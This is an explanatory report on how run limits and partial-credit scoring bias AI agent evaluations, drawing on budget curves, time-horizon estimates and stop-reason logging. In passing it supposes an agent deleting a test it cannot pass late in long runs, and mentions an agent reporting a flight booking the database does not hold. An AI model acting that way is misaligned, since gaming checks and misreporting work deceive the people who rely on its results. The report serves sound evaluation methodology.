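# Cut-off agent runs and partial-credit scoring: how they bias evaluations and how to correct for it

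## Agent runs, their limits and their scores

An AI agent is a language model plus software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files or searching the web. Evaluators test agents by giving them tasks with checkable results and grading what they produce. Most of these tests stop the agent after a fixed number of steps, tokens or minutes, and some give partial credit for completing part of a task. There are good reasons for both practices, but both change what the score means.

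### One run, from instruction to grade

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a typical coding task in which the agent must fix a flaw that lets someone bypass a login check by leaving the password field empty. One attempt at such a task is a run, also called a trial, rollout, episode or, in some software, sample.

The model only takes in and produces text. The harness is the software that does everything else. It sends the model its instructions, carries out its tool calls, enforces limits and calls the grader. Anthropic distinguishes an agent harness, which lets the model act, from an evaluation harness, which runs and grades the tasks. This report uses "harness" for both because either can end a run.

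A run on the login task might begin with the harness launching a sealed copy of the project and sending the model the instruction and a list of tools. The model replies with some reasoning and a request to read the files in the login folder. The harness fetches the files and adds their text to the conversation. That exchange is one step, made up of one action by the model and the environment's response. In the following steps the model edits a file, runs the tests, sees one fail and edits again, until it submits. The grader then tries an empty password and a missing one, and may also check that the security log shows a blocked attempt. The score depends on the state of the environment, not the agent's account of it, because an agent can report that it booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The run's trajectory is the full record of thoughts, actions and observations.

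### Tokens, memory and time

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness sends the conversation so far again at every step. *TokenCast* (2026) explains that anything a step leaves in the context makes the input to every later call longer.

The arithmetic is simple and somewhat surprising. Suppose the conversation opens with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 2,000 more. Over *n* steps the model reads

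10,000*n* + 2,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens. For 50 steps that comes to 2.95 million, and for 100 steps to 10.9 million. Twice the steps cost nearly four times the tokens.

Input also far exceeds output in real use. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 357,000 steps from 43 developers' daily work with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The models processed 54.9 billion input tokens, of which 52.6 billion were earlier context that the providers had cached, and generated only 0.19 billion. Providers charge roughly a tenth of the normal input price for cached text, but it still made up 59.5% of the estimated bill, compared with 11.2% for the models' output.

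So the effect of "a limit of 500,000 tokens" depends on which tokens count. In Inspect, the harness that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes, a token limit covers all tokens by default. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, an evaluator can instead count only output, or a weighted mix such as a tenth of the input plus all the output. If the model in the example writes 300 tokens per step, its 50-step run uses about 3 million tokens by the default count, 15,000 by output alone and 310,000 by the mix. A 500,000-token limit would therefore stop the run at about its nineteenth step under the default count, but would not stop it under either of the others.

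Long runs are also limited by the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. By its hundredth step, the example run's conversation is 208,000 tokens long, too long for a 200,000-token window. Harnesses handle this through compaction, in which they replace older parts of the conversation with a summary, delete old tool results, or drop the oldest messages. Inspect does this by default when the input reaches 90% of the window. UK AISI's *Compaction* notes that this changes only what the model sees, while the harness keeps the whole history. Someone reading the trajectory afterwards may therefore see information that the agent no longer had by the end of the run. Discarding context doesn't always save money. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns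 working out what was missing and rereading the material.

Wall-clock time doesn't closely track steps or tokens. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues gathered, tools took about 60% of the time between a user's request and the agent's final answer, and the model's generation took about 40%. Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all calls but 85% of tool time. A single slow compilation can use up a time limit of several minutes while counting as one step. Clock time also includes queueing for the provider's servers, which has nothing to do with the agent, so Inspect offers a separate limit on working time that excludes most waiting.

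### Why evaluators set limits

The most obvious reason to limit runs is money. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models one attempt at each of 46 long command-line tasks, with a limit of 90 minutes per attempt. The average run took 239 steps (the paper calls them "episodes"), used 9.8 million tokens and cost $10.79 at list prices without cache discounts. Running all 17 models once on the benchmark therefore costs about $8,400, and five attempts per task would cost five times that. The single attempts also take about 48 days of running time in total. Evaluators run tasks in parallel, but a batch finishes only when its slowest run does, so turnaround also depends on the limit.

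Limits are also meant to make results comparable by giving every model the same allowance. But one model in that benchmark, Hy3, averaged 176 minutes per task under the nominal 90-minute limit, so either the limit or the clock must have worked differently for it.

UK AISI recommends limits because a model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic prospect of completing, and because commands sometimes hang indefinitely. Agents are not good at noticing when they are stuck. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 software bugs, four times each. The models generally spent more tokens on the 100 bugs that every model failed to fix than on the 230 that every model fixed. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. In the more expensive runs, agents kept viewing and editing the same files.

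### Truncation and termination

A run can end of itself, because the agent submits, gives up or reaches a state that settles the matter. That is termination. Truncation is the harness stopping a run at its limit while the agent is still working. On the login task, an agent that submits a wrong fix at step 30 has terminated. An agent that is still running tests when the harness cuts it off at step 50 has not, and nobody knows what it would have done by step 80. (Statisticians call such an observation censored.)

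Most score tables don't distinguish runs that were cut off from runs that finished but failed. Inspect grades a truncated run on whatever is in place when it reaches the limit, and according to its manual the grade is nearly always "incorrect". In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li and colleagues found that 518 of the 660 runs that failed to resolve their task (79%) were still in progress when time ran out.

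This problem first arose in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of a state, meaning the total reward still to come from there. After each step they move the estimate towards *r* + γ*v*(*s*′), where *r* is the reward just received, *v*(*s*′) is the estimated value of the next state and γ is a discount slightly below 1. At a true end no more reward follows, so the target is *r* alone. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that programmers commonly used this shortened target even when a training episode had only run out of time. A state with much reward still to come is then treated as final on some visits and valued properly on others, so its estimate settles on an inaccurate average. With the correct target, a simulated one-legged robot trained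 only in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million. The mistake persisted for years. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022 only one of the four top search results for a popular algorithm's tutorial handled the two endings properly. The maintainers of Gym, a standard interface for such experiments, replaced its single "done" signal with two, "terminated" and "truncated", so that old code would fail visibly instead of repeating the error.

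The Farama Foundation counts reaching a time limit as termination when the limit is part of the task, and this exception also applies to agents. If the task is to patch a server within an hour, and the agent is told this, an unfinished patch is a failure. But most limits in agent evaluations are there to protect the evaluator's budget, and reaching one of those is much weaker evidence about the agent.

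### All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a run earns 1 if it passes every required check and 0 otherwise. The average over runs is the completion rate. SWE-bench Verified, the collection of bugs that Bai and colleagues used, counts a fix only if the failing tests now pass and no previously passing test fails. Partial credit gives a score between 0 and 1, either for milestones (intermediate results that a grader can check) or for closeness to a target. On the login task, an evaluator might give half a mark for rejecting empty passwords and half for rejecting missing ones. Some graders combine all-or-nothing scoring with partial credit by counting a run as a pass if its weighted score reaches a threshold.

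Partial credit is most appealing when few runs complete their tasks. Of the 782 runs in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, 50 reached the pass threshold of 0.95, 241 scored below 0.05, and the other 491 fell in between. At a threshold of 1.0, ten of the 17 models tied with no tasks passed. Li and colleagues conclude that partial credit is necessary to rank models when tasks are this hard. Partial credit does break the ties, but it ranks models by average progress, and that ranking agreed only moderately with the ranking by tasks passed (a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

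### Three questions behind one score

Someone who reads "30%" in a table of results may want to know any of three things:

- **Success within the budget.** Does the agent finish the task within budget *B*, the limit that the evaluator chose?
- **Success with ample budget.** Could the agent finish if it had as much time and as many tokens as it could use?
- **Behaviour at working length.** How does the agent act over a run as long as those in real use?

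Bias is a systematic gap between a measurement and the quantity someone takes it to measure. Unlike noise, it doesn't shrink with more runs. Whether a capped score is biased therefore depends on which of these questions the reader has in mind.

In a hypothetical evaluation, an agent makes 100 runs with a limit of 50 steps. It finishes 30 of them, and the harness truncates the other 70. The resulting score of 30% is a sound estimate of success within 50 steps. If the agent would have finished 75 runs with a limit of 400 steps, though, 30% is 45 points too low as an estimate of what it can do with ample budget. Suppose that in 12 of the longer runs, the agent also deletes a test it cannot get to pass, at some point after step 200. Runs capped at 50 steps would not reveal this behavior, however many the evaluator made. Giving each truncated run half a mark as partial credit would raise the average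 score to 0.65, which is neither the completion rate at 50 steps nor the one at 400, and would still not reveal the deleted tests.

If *T* is the number of steps the agent needs to finish, the capped score estimates the probability that *T* ≤ *B*. It misses runs that would have finished after more than *B* steps, so it is a lower bound on success with ample budget, provided that a correct result ends the run. Otherwise, the agent can keep working and spoil a correct result. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models working on a set of medical questions reached a correct answer and then moved away from it.

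The size of the gap varies widely. The same study raised the allowance on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million, and the average score rose by 11.7 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, going from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added 0.3 points. Bai and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same model on the same bug and found that accuracy stopped improving after the second-cheapest of the four. That is weak evidence that limits do no harm, because runs that are going badly tend to become long. Measuring how much a limit lowers scores requires runs with a higher limit and a budget curve, which plots the score against the budget allowed.

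Most real requests are short. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the median request took 38 seconds, and one in a hundred took 44 minutes or more. But context carries over between requests in a session, and the longest 1% of sessions ran past 1,100 steps. These were the researchers' own sessions, so other people's use may look different. Agents are also working for longer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, which show that the 99.9th percentile of uninterrupted work rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. By November 2026, *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, a guide for software engineers, was describing agents for tasks that take days or weeks. An evaluation that stops at 50 steps or 90 minutes provides no data on how an agent behaves beyond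 that point.

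## Choosing a limit by measuring how scores grow with budget

Measuring how much a limit lowers the score requires results at several limits. One batch of long runs can provide them all if the harness records how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its score. With a smaller limit, runs that reached their score within that limit would have kept it, and the rest would have scored zero.

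### Building the curve

For a single run, McFadyen and colleagues define

*S*(*t*) = *s* if κ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise,

where *s* is the best score the run ever earned and κ is the number of tokens it had used when it first earned that score. The budget curve is the average of *S*(*t*) over all runs.

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent on the login task five times, with a limit of 10 million tokens per run. Three runs pass, after 0.8, 2 and 7 million tokens. The fourth submits a wrong fix and ends, and the harness cuts off the fifth at 10 million. The curve is at zero until 0.8 million tokens, then rises to 20%, to 40% at 2 million and to 60% at 7 million. With a limit of 1 million tokens, the evaluator would have reported a score of 20% instead of 60%.

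This curve can never fall, because a run keeps its best score even if the agent later spoils the work. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission of each run, solve rates dropped on most of their benchmarks. Under this definition, a run that earns 0.3 early and 0.5 later counts as zero until it reaches 0.5, although a harness that stopped it in between would have recorded 0.3. Logging every improvement works better for partial scores, if grading takes little enough time and compute to repeat during a run.

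A more serious assumption is that the agent would have worked the same way under a smaller limit. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, notes that a curve read off single long runs matches one built from separate runs at each budget only if the agent's behavior doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. A person with a week for a job plans it differently from a person with a day, and an agent that knows its budget may do the same. METR says it is unclear how big this effect is. In the discussion of Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that curves made by cutting agents off early probably fall well short of the best performance available at each cost. The low-budget part of such a curve is therefore a fair estimate of how these runs would have scored under a tight limit, but it probably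 underestimates what the agent could do if it planned for that limit.

### The slope at the limit

The most useful number to take from the curve is how fast it is still rising where the runs stop. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

slope = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Dividing a gain per doubling by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts it to a gain per tenfold increase. If an agent scores 60.5% at 5 million tokens and 62% at 10 million, the slope is 1.5/0.301, or about 5 points per tenfold increase. If the curve stayed straight on a logarithmic scale, the score would reach about 67% at 100 million tokens, but these runs alone are not enough to know whether it would.

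McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below 1 point as a plateau. This convention is sensible, but with realistic numbers of runs, very few late successes decide whether a score counts as still rising. For a model with 500 runs on a 100-task benchmark (five per task), two runs that first succeed in the second half of the budget are enough. On FrontierMath, where the study used only 12 problems, one late success among 60 runs gives a slope of 5.5 points. Evaluators should therefore report how many late successes a slope is based on.

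### What larger budgets added on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues at UK AISI plotted budget curves for 12 models on seven benchmarks. They ran six of the models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on the five main benchmarks. The other two benchmarks test cybersecurity. For those, they reused earlier UK AISI runs, which cover ten models on a suite of 71 short tasks and five models on one long exercise, The Last Ones.

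The researchers changed the usual setup in three ways. They raised the limit to between 5 and 30 million tokens per run on the main benchmarks, and higher on the cyber tasks. They also turned on compaction and let the agent submit up to 999 answers per run. A second model ended the run once three or more submissions in a row amounted to the same answer. Each model ran each task ten times. In five runs the harness confirmed only that it had received the answer, and in the other five it reported whether the answer was correct.

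The table shows how much the average score rose between the highest limit in published evaluations and the study's own limit. The last column divides that gain by the width of the interval, so that each benchmark can be compared with the slope above.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Top of published range (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
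| FrontierMath | Hard mathematics | 1M | 10M | +11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 64,000 | 5M | +11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3M | 10M | +1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16M | 30M | +0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10M | +0.3 | 0.1 |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, with reported margins of ±11.0 points for FrontierMath and ±10.4 for Humanity's Last Exam. TerminalBench is the easiest row to misread as a plateau, because its gain of 1.3 points comes from raising the limit by barely a third. Per tenfold increase in the limit, its gain is closer to FrontierMath's than to SWE-Bench Pro's. By the one-point rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving on the short cyber tasks at 50 million.

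A month later, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software tasks, including TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. This seems to contradict the table because the two measure from different starting points. The table starts from the upper end of the limits used in published evaluations, and the post starts near the lower end. Published limits on TerminalBench run from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours per task, which McFadyen and colleagues converted to roughly 1 to 7.3 million tokens by checking how much their own runs had used by then. On SWE-Bench Pro, limits of 50 to 250 turns came to between 473,000 and 16 million tokens. Most of the 25% gain therefore lies within the range that evaluators already use. On SWE-Bench Pro, an evaluator who allows 50 turns would see scores rise much more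 from a larger budget than one who already allows 250, where the curve is close to flat.

(The post also doesn't specify whether 25% means percentage points or a relative increase. The average score of a single run at the study's limit was about 66% on both benchmarks, so a relative rise of 25% would be about 13 points.)

Readers often can't tell which part of the curve a published score comes from. McFadyen and colleagues went through 61 published sources for scores on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

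### What newer models do with a larger budget

A newer model can beat an older one by solving the same tasks with fewer tokens, or by solving tasks the older one could not. A tight limit would capture most of the improvement only in the first case. McFadyen and colleagues separated reach (the share of tasks a model solves in at least two independent runs), reliability (how often it solves the tasks within its reach) and efficiency (how many output tokens those solutions take).

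Reach improved with newer models on all six benchmarks, and on most of them the gains were concentrated on harder tasks. Reliability improved on all but HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four of the six, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The efficiency comparison is a little unfair to newer models, because the harder tasks they can solve take more tokens, but the results were similar when restricted to tasks that every model could solve. Most recent progress has therefore been of a kind that a low limit can hide. UK AISI's July post adds that, despite the average gains, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

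### Why a limit cuts off the longest tasks first

The July post also compares the tokens a task requires with the time it takes a skilled human. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, UK AISI took the fewest tokens that any agent in its data had used to succeed. Tokens rose as a power of human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long requires roughly five to ten times the tokens. Because these are the lowest successful token counts, the pattern isn't only due to agents wasting tokens on hard tasks.

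A fixed limit therefore cuts off runs on long tasks but not on short ones. If a one-hour task takes 1 million tokens and the exponent is 1, an agent limited to 2.5 million tokens can't finish any task longer than two and a half hours, however capable it is. The Last Ones would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The size of the exponent is less certain than its direction. UK AISI illustrates the relationship with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. If a week means 40 working hours, tokens rise a millionfold while time rises 2,400-fold, which implies an exponent of about 1.8. The illustration may describe typical runs rather than those that use the fewest tokens, but an evaluator who relied on it would set far larger budgets for week-long tasks than the fitted exponent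 gives. In mathematics the relationship seems to be flatter. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tested whether tokens per correct answer grow faster than the solving times of the fastest humans on a well-known set of programming puzzles. For GPT-5.4 the exponent was 0.644, which means that tokens grew more slowly than solving times, contrary to the hypothesis. However, the fit excludes the harder problems, which the model solved less than half the time.

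The same relationship helps explain why benchmark scores rise so smoothly with budget. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues look at one task at a time and find an S-shaped curve, with success rare until the budget nears what the task requires and then becoming common over a fairly narrow range. If the budgets that a benchmark's tasks require are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget puts about the same number of additional tasks within reach, and the average score rises in a straight line on that scale. UK AISI had seen this pattern earlier in 2026 in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, and about 8% of UK AISI's tasks were first solved between 10 and 50 million tokens.

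A rising curve therefore doesn't necessarily mean that agents are succeeding by using more and more compute on the same problem. Redwood Research distinguishes agents that use more compute because they complete larger tasks, which would also have cost more to give to a human, from agents that use more compute relative to what a human would cost for the same task. Only the second kind makes AI work less economical. Setting the same token limit for every task penalizes both.

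### What this does to time horizons

A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds with a given probability. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the model's success rate against task length and find where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A token limit shortens the horizon because it lowers success mainly on long tasks. METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens.

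UK AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon of frontier models on cyber tasks was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the preceding year, the trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. UK AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the 2.5-million limit. A trend 60% steeper would double every 2.9 months, although the 4.7-month and 60% estimates cover somewhat different periods.

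The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, so the estimate extrapolates beyond the data. UK AISI kept the 2.5-million-token limit partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon, according to the same post. The July estimates use a penalized fit, which gives a finite answer even when a model succeeds at nearly everything, but the answer then depends heavily on the penalty. The 2-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with the earlier post, in which the model Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. Presumably the figure is a point on a trend fitted across several models rather than the horizon of the best one.

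Tokens also don't seem to be the only limit on agents in long tasks. The budget rose twentyfold, but the horizon rose only sevenfold. If tokens were the only limit, then with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0 the horizon would have risen at least twentyfold.

The 2.5-million-token limit is still reasonable, because it keeps results comparable with older ones and separates models that would otherwise all score near 100%. But the resulting horizon is specific to that budget, so anyone quoting it has to state the budget too.

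### One long run or several short ones

The same total budget can go to one long run or several shorter, independent ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten runs of a tenth the length, counting the ten as a success if any of them solved the task. At the full budget, the ten short runs did better on average in every case, but the margin varied widely.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten short runs pull ahead |
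|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30M |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10M |

HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam are question-answering benchmarks without tools, and a fresh attempt at a question uses little of the budget. On the other three benchmarks, the agent has to build on its own work over many steps, so splitting the budget across several runs helps only when each run is long enough to make substantial progress. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

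Jorgensen and colleagues explain why short runs are a poor substitute for long ones on agent tasks. The number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies little between its successful runs, at least on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the requirement for one task centers on 10 million tokens, and two-thirds of runs need between about 6 and 16 million. A single run with 10 million tokens then succeeds about half the time. A run with 1 million tokens is five standard deviations below the center on the logarithmic scale, so ten such runs, which use the same total number of tokens, will almost certainly all fail.

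In some settings, independent runs do eventually overtake one long run. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured how the quality of agents' solutions to open-ended problems changed with the number of tokens used. The agents improved quickly at first, but their gains shrank until continuing a run was worse than drawing fresh samples, while human contestants in past competitions kept improving at a growing rate. A long limit on this kind of task can be a poor use of a fixed budget.

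The ten-run figures also depend on someone being able to pick out the correct answer afterwards. It is reasonable to assume this when a proof checker or a thorough test suite checks the answers. But an imperfect check passes some wrong answers, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* shows that more attempts cannot lower the rate at which this happens, so accuracy has an upper bound however large the budget.

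Repeated submission within a run also raises scores. Compared with the first submission alone, the gain ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, and the other three benchmarks gained between 10 and 15 points each. Telling the agent whether each answer was correct made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Such feedback is realistic for a programmer with a test suite but much less so for a doctor treating a patient. Most published evaluations allow one submission and give no such feedback, so the curves of McFadyen and colleagues are higher than a standard setup would produce at the same budget. An evaluator shouldn't use them directly to estimate how much a conventional limit lowers scores.

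### When a flat curve is not a ceiling

A curve can stop rising before the model reaches the limit of what it can do, as HealthBench suggests. Its curve is flat from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, yet resubmission added 14 points on the same questions and ten parallel runs added 28. These gains are not strictly comparable with the curve, because they count an answer as a success if it scores above a fixed threshold, while the curve uses graded scores. Runs almost never got near 10 million tokens, because the harness ended them once the agent began repeating itself, so the flat stretch is mostly evidence that agents ran out of new answers in this setup. McFadyen and colleagues list several explanations that they can't tell apart: the questions may depend on knowledge that no amount of thinking supplies, the grading model may be at the end of its useful range, or the harness may suit the task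 badly.

Other limits can also flatten a curve. A cap on turns ends a run even if tokens remain, and so does a full context window when the harness has no compaction. The example run in the previous section fills a 200,000-token window at about step 96, after using about 10 million tokens in total. Without compaction, its curve is flat from there on, even with a token limit of 50 million. An evaluator who sees a plateau should first check that runs were still active after the plateau begins, and then change one part of the setup at a time to see whether the curve changes.

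The score at which a curve flattens matters as well as its slope. On The Last Ones, the curves of the oldest and newest of the five models had both flattened. McFadyen and colleagues think the oldest, Sonnet 4.5, had reached the limit of its abilities, while the newest, Mythos Preview, had completed most of the exercise and had little left to gain.

Some plateaus are real but specific to one generation of models. In MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), performance levels off past some number of tokens for models from every release period, but the largest useful budget grows over time. On PaperBench, for example, where agents try to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, human researchers scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, suggests that the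 agents' shorter limit may have been reasonable in April 2025, when the best models stopped improving after a few hours. A limit that is long enough for one generation can be too short for the next, so evaluators have to measure the curve again for each new model.

### Where to set the limit

If the curve flattens and the checks above find no artificial cause, the evaluator can set the limit slightly above the budget where it flattens. Choosing a limit is harder when the curve is still rising at the largest budget the evaluator can use. METR's review of capability metrics notes that reporting the score "at the plateau" then has no clear meaning. The evaluator can instead report the slope along with the score, or fix a target score and report the budget needed to reach it, although the second option gives no result for a model that never reaches the target.

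Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes, and used this measure in a joint study with UK AISI. Cost per success is high when the limit is so small that almost no runs succeed, and it rises again when the limit is so large that much of the money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. UK AISI recommends looking for the limit between these extremes where cost per success is lowest, and its own tests on difficult tasks did show such a minimum.

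The dip shows where successes are cheapest, but it is a poor guide to capability. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of runs with 1 million tokens and gains 10 points with every doubling, and that each run uses its whole allowance at a price of $1 per million. A success costs $10 with a limit of 1 or 2 million tokens, about $13 with 4 million and $20 with 8 million. Successes are cheapest at 2 million or less, where the agent scores at most 20%, but its score reaches 40% at 8 million and is still rising. An evaluator who wants to know whether the agent can do something dangerous at all should set the limit well past the dip.

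The cost of doing so is often tolerable for a single run. In the joint study, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost UK AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Most of the expense comes from running many tasks several times each. A cheaper evaluation may be possible for some purposes. Jorgensen and colleagues found that a statistical model fitted to 20 runs, each stopped at 1 million tokens, was enough to distinguish successive model generations, whereas the full evaluation took 535 runs of up to 50 million. Their method did not solve the problem of predicting which new tasks a new model could complete, which is usually what evaluators of dangerous capabilities most want to know. The planning section covers minimum budgets and cheaper staged designs.

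The research group Epoch AI built the *MirrorCode* benchmark with METR, and it shows what happens when evaluators budget for the length of the work instead. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and test its own version against some of the test cases, but others are hidden. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that many software benchmarks cap spending at about $1 to $10 per task. On MirrorCode, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI help. A $10 limit would have stopped that run at about 4% of its total spending. When the benchmark launched in June 2026, the same model led with a 56% solve rate, which left plenty of room for improvement.

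MirrorCode's budgets can still cut runs off. For the original paper, Epoch AI allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt on most programs and set no time limit. For its leaderboard, it allows 10 billion tokens but only seven days. A run on one of the largest tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days, so the leaderboard's time limit would have stopped it before it was halfway through.

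## Recording why each run ended and estimating from unfinished runs

A higher limit can only help runs that the old limit stopped, so an evaluator needs to know how the failed runs ended before raising it. A single "failed" label doesn't record this. The evaluator also needs this information to compute a success rate when some runs crashed, gave up or ran out of budget, because each of these endings must be handled differently.

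### What to log

The log needs to record both why each run stopped and the grader's result, as separate entries, because an agent may have finished the work by the time it reaches its limit. *FDE-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can configure environments for deploying software. Step or time limits ended 226 of its 952 valid runs, and 123 of those 226 still passed when the benchmark replayed them. Marking every run that hit a limit as a failure would have been wrong for more than half of them.

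Some benchmarks deliberately fail an agent that reaches the goal but runs out of steps before reporting that it has finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical environments, counts a run as a success only if the agent makes that report. It therefore gives two rates, one for reaching the goal state and one for also reporting it correctly.

The table lists the stop reasons worth separating, and how to treat each one when estimating success within the limit.

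| Stop reason | What happened | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct submission | The agent submits and the grader accepts | Success, dated by the tokens used so far |
| Wrong submission | The agent submits and the grader rejects | Final failure |
| Giving up | The agent stops without an answer | Final failure |
| Limit reached | The harness stops a working agent (log which limit: steps, tokens, time or context) | Unfinished, unless the work already passes |
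| Repetition guard | The harness stops an agent that keeps repeating itself | Final failure under this harness |
| Harness error | The sandbox, model provider or grader breaks for reasons unrelated to the agent | Unfinished from the moment of the error |

The harness should record the stop reason when the run ends, because it can be hard to reconstruct later. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of methods for shortening an agent's context, had to infer some of its timeouts afterwards. In *RestoreBench* (2026), where agents repair failed simulations of power grids, the environment assigns every run a status by fixed rules. The statuses include separate codes for model failures and tool failures, although neither occurred in the reported experiments.

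Harness errors are the hardest to classify. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found some memory and disk limits so tight that the reference solution, the grader or the agent reached them. An out-of-memory failure may therefore be the fault of the benchmark or the agent, so it helps to keep the original error message for someone to check.

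### How failed runs end

Li and colleagues counted 660 unresolved runs on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, of which 518 (79%) timed out. In another 124 (19%) the agent stopped on its own, and the remaining 3% were harness errors. But 782 runs less 50 passes leaves 732 unresolved runs, so 72 are unaccounted for. Even if none of those 72 timed out, timeouts would account for 71% of the 732.

Judging by their partial scores, most of the timed-out runs were far from finished. But in 14 of the 124 runs that agents ended themselves, the agent had earned at least three-quarters of the available credit and quit early because it judged the task finished. Seven different models did this on the same legal task, each with about 20 minutes left. A longer limit would not help these 14 runs, though it might help some of the timed-out ones.

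The share of failed runs that end in a timeout differs a lot between setups. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version of the benchmark, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed runs timed out before the agent finished. The share was 68% under the Claude Code harness and 18% under Gemini CLI. The harnesses ran different sets of models, so the harness alone may not explain the gap.

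*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) shows that even "limit reached" can be too coarse a label. It tests agents on 200 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry. For each question, the agent has 24 steps to write an input file for the PHREEQC simulator, run it, find the relevant result and write the letter of its answer to a file. Gemini 3 Flash reached the step limit without committing to an answer on 117 questions, and the grader couldn't read its answer on another 32. Of the 50 readable answers it gave, 47 were right, so its accuracy was 94% on those questions but 23.5% overall.

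In that setup, the agent had to open the simulator's output section by section. When Zhang and colleagues put the output directly into the conversation instead, the number of runs that reached the ceiling without committing to an answer fell from 117 to 57, and the score doubled to 47%. Accuracy on readable answers hardly changed, at 92%.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also reached the step ceiling in most of their failures (68% and 62%). According to the paper's trajectory analysis, they had already committed to an answer by then, but its expert review describes some Opus runs as using up all their steps without committing to one. Logging whether each run had an answer at the cutoff would have resolved this inconsistency. None of GPT-5.1's failures reached the ceiling. It gave wrong answers after about its usual number of steps, so extra steps would not have helped.

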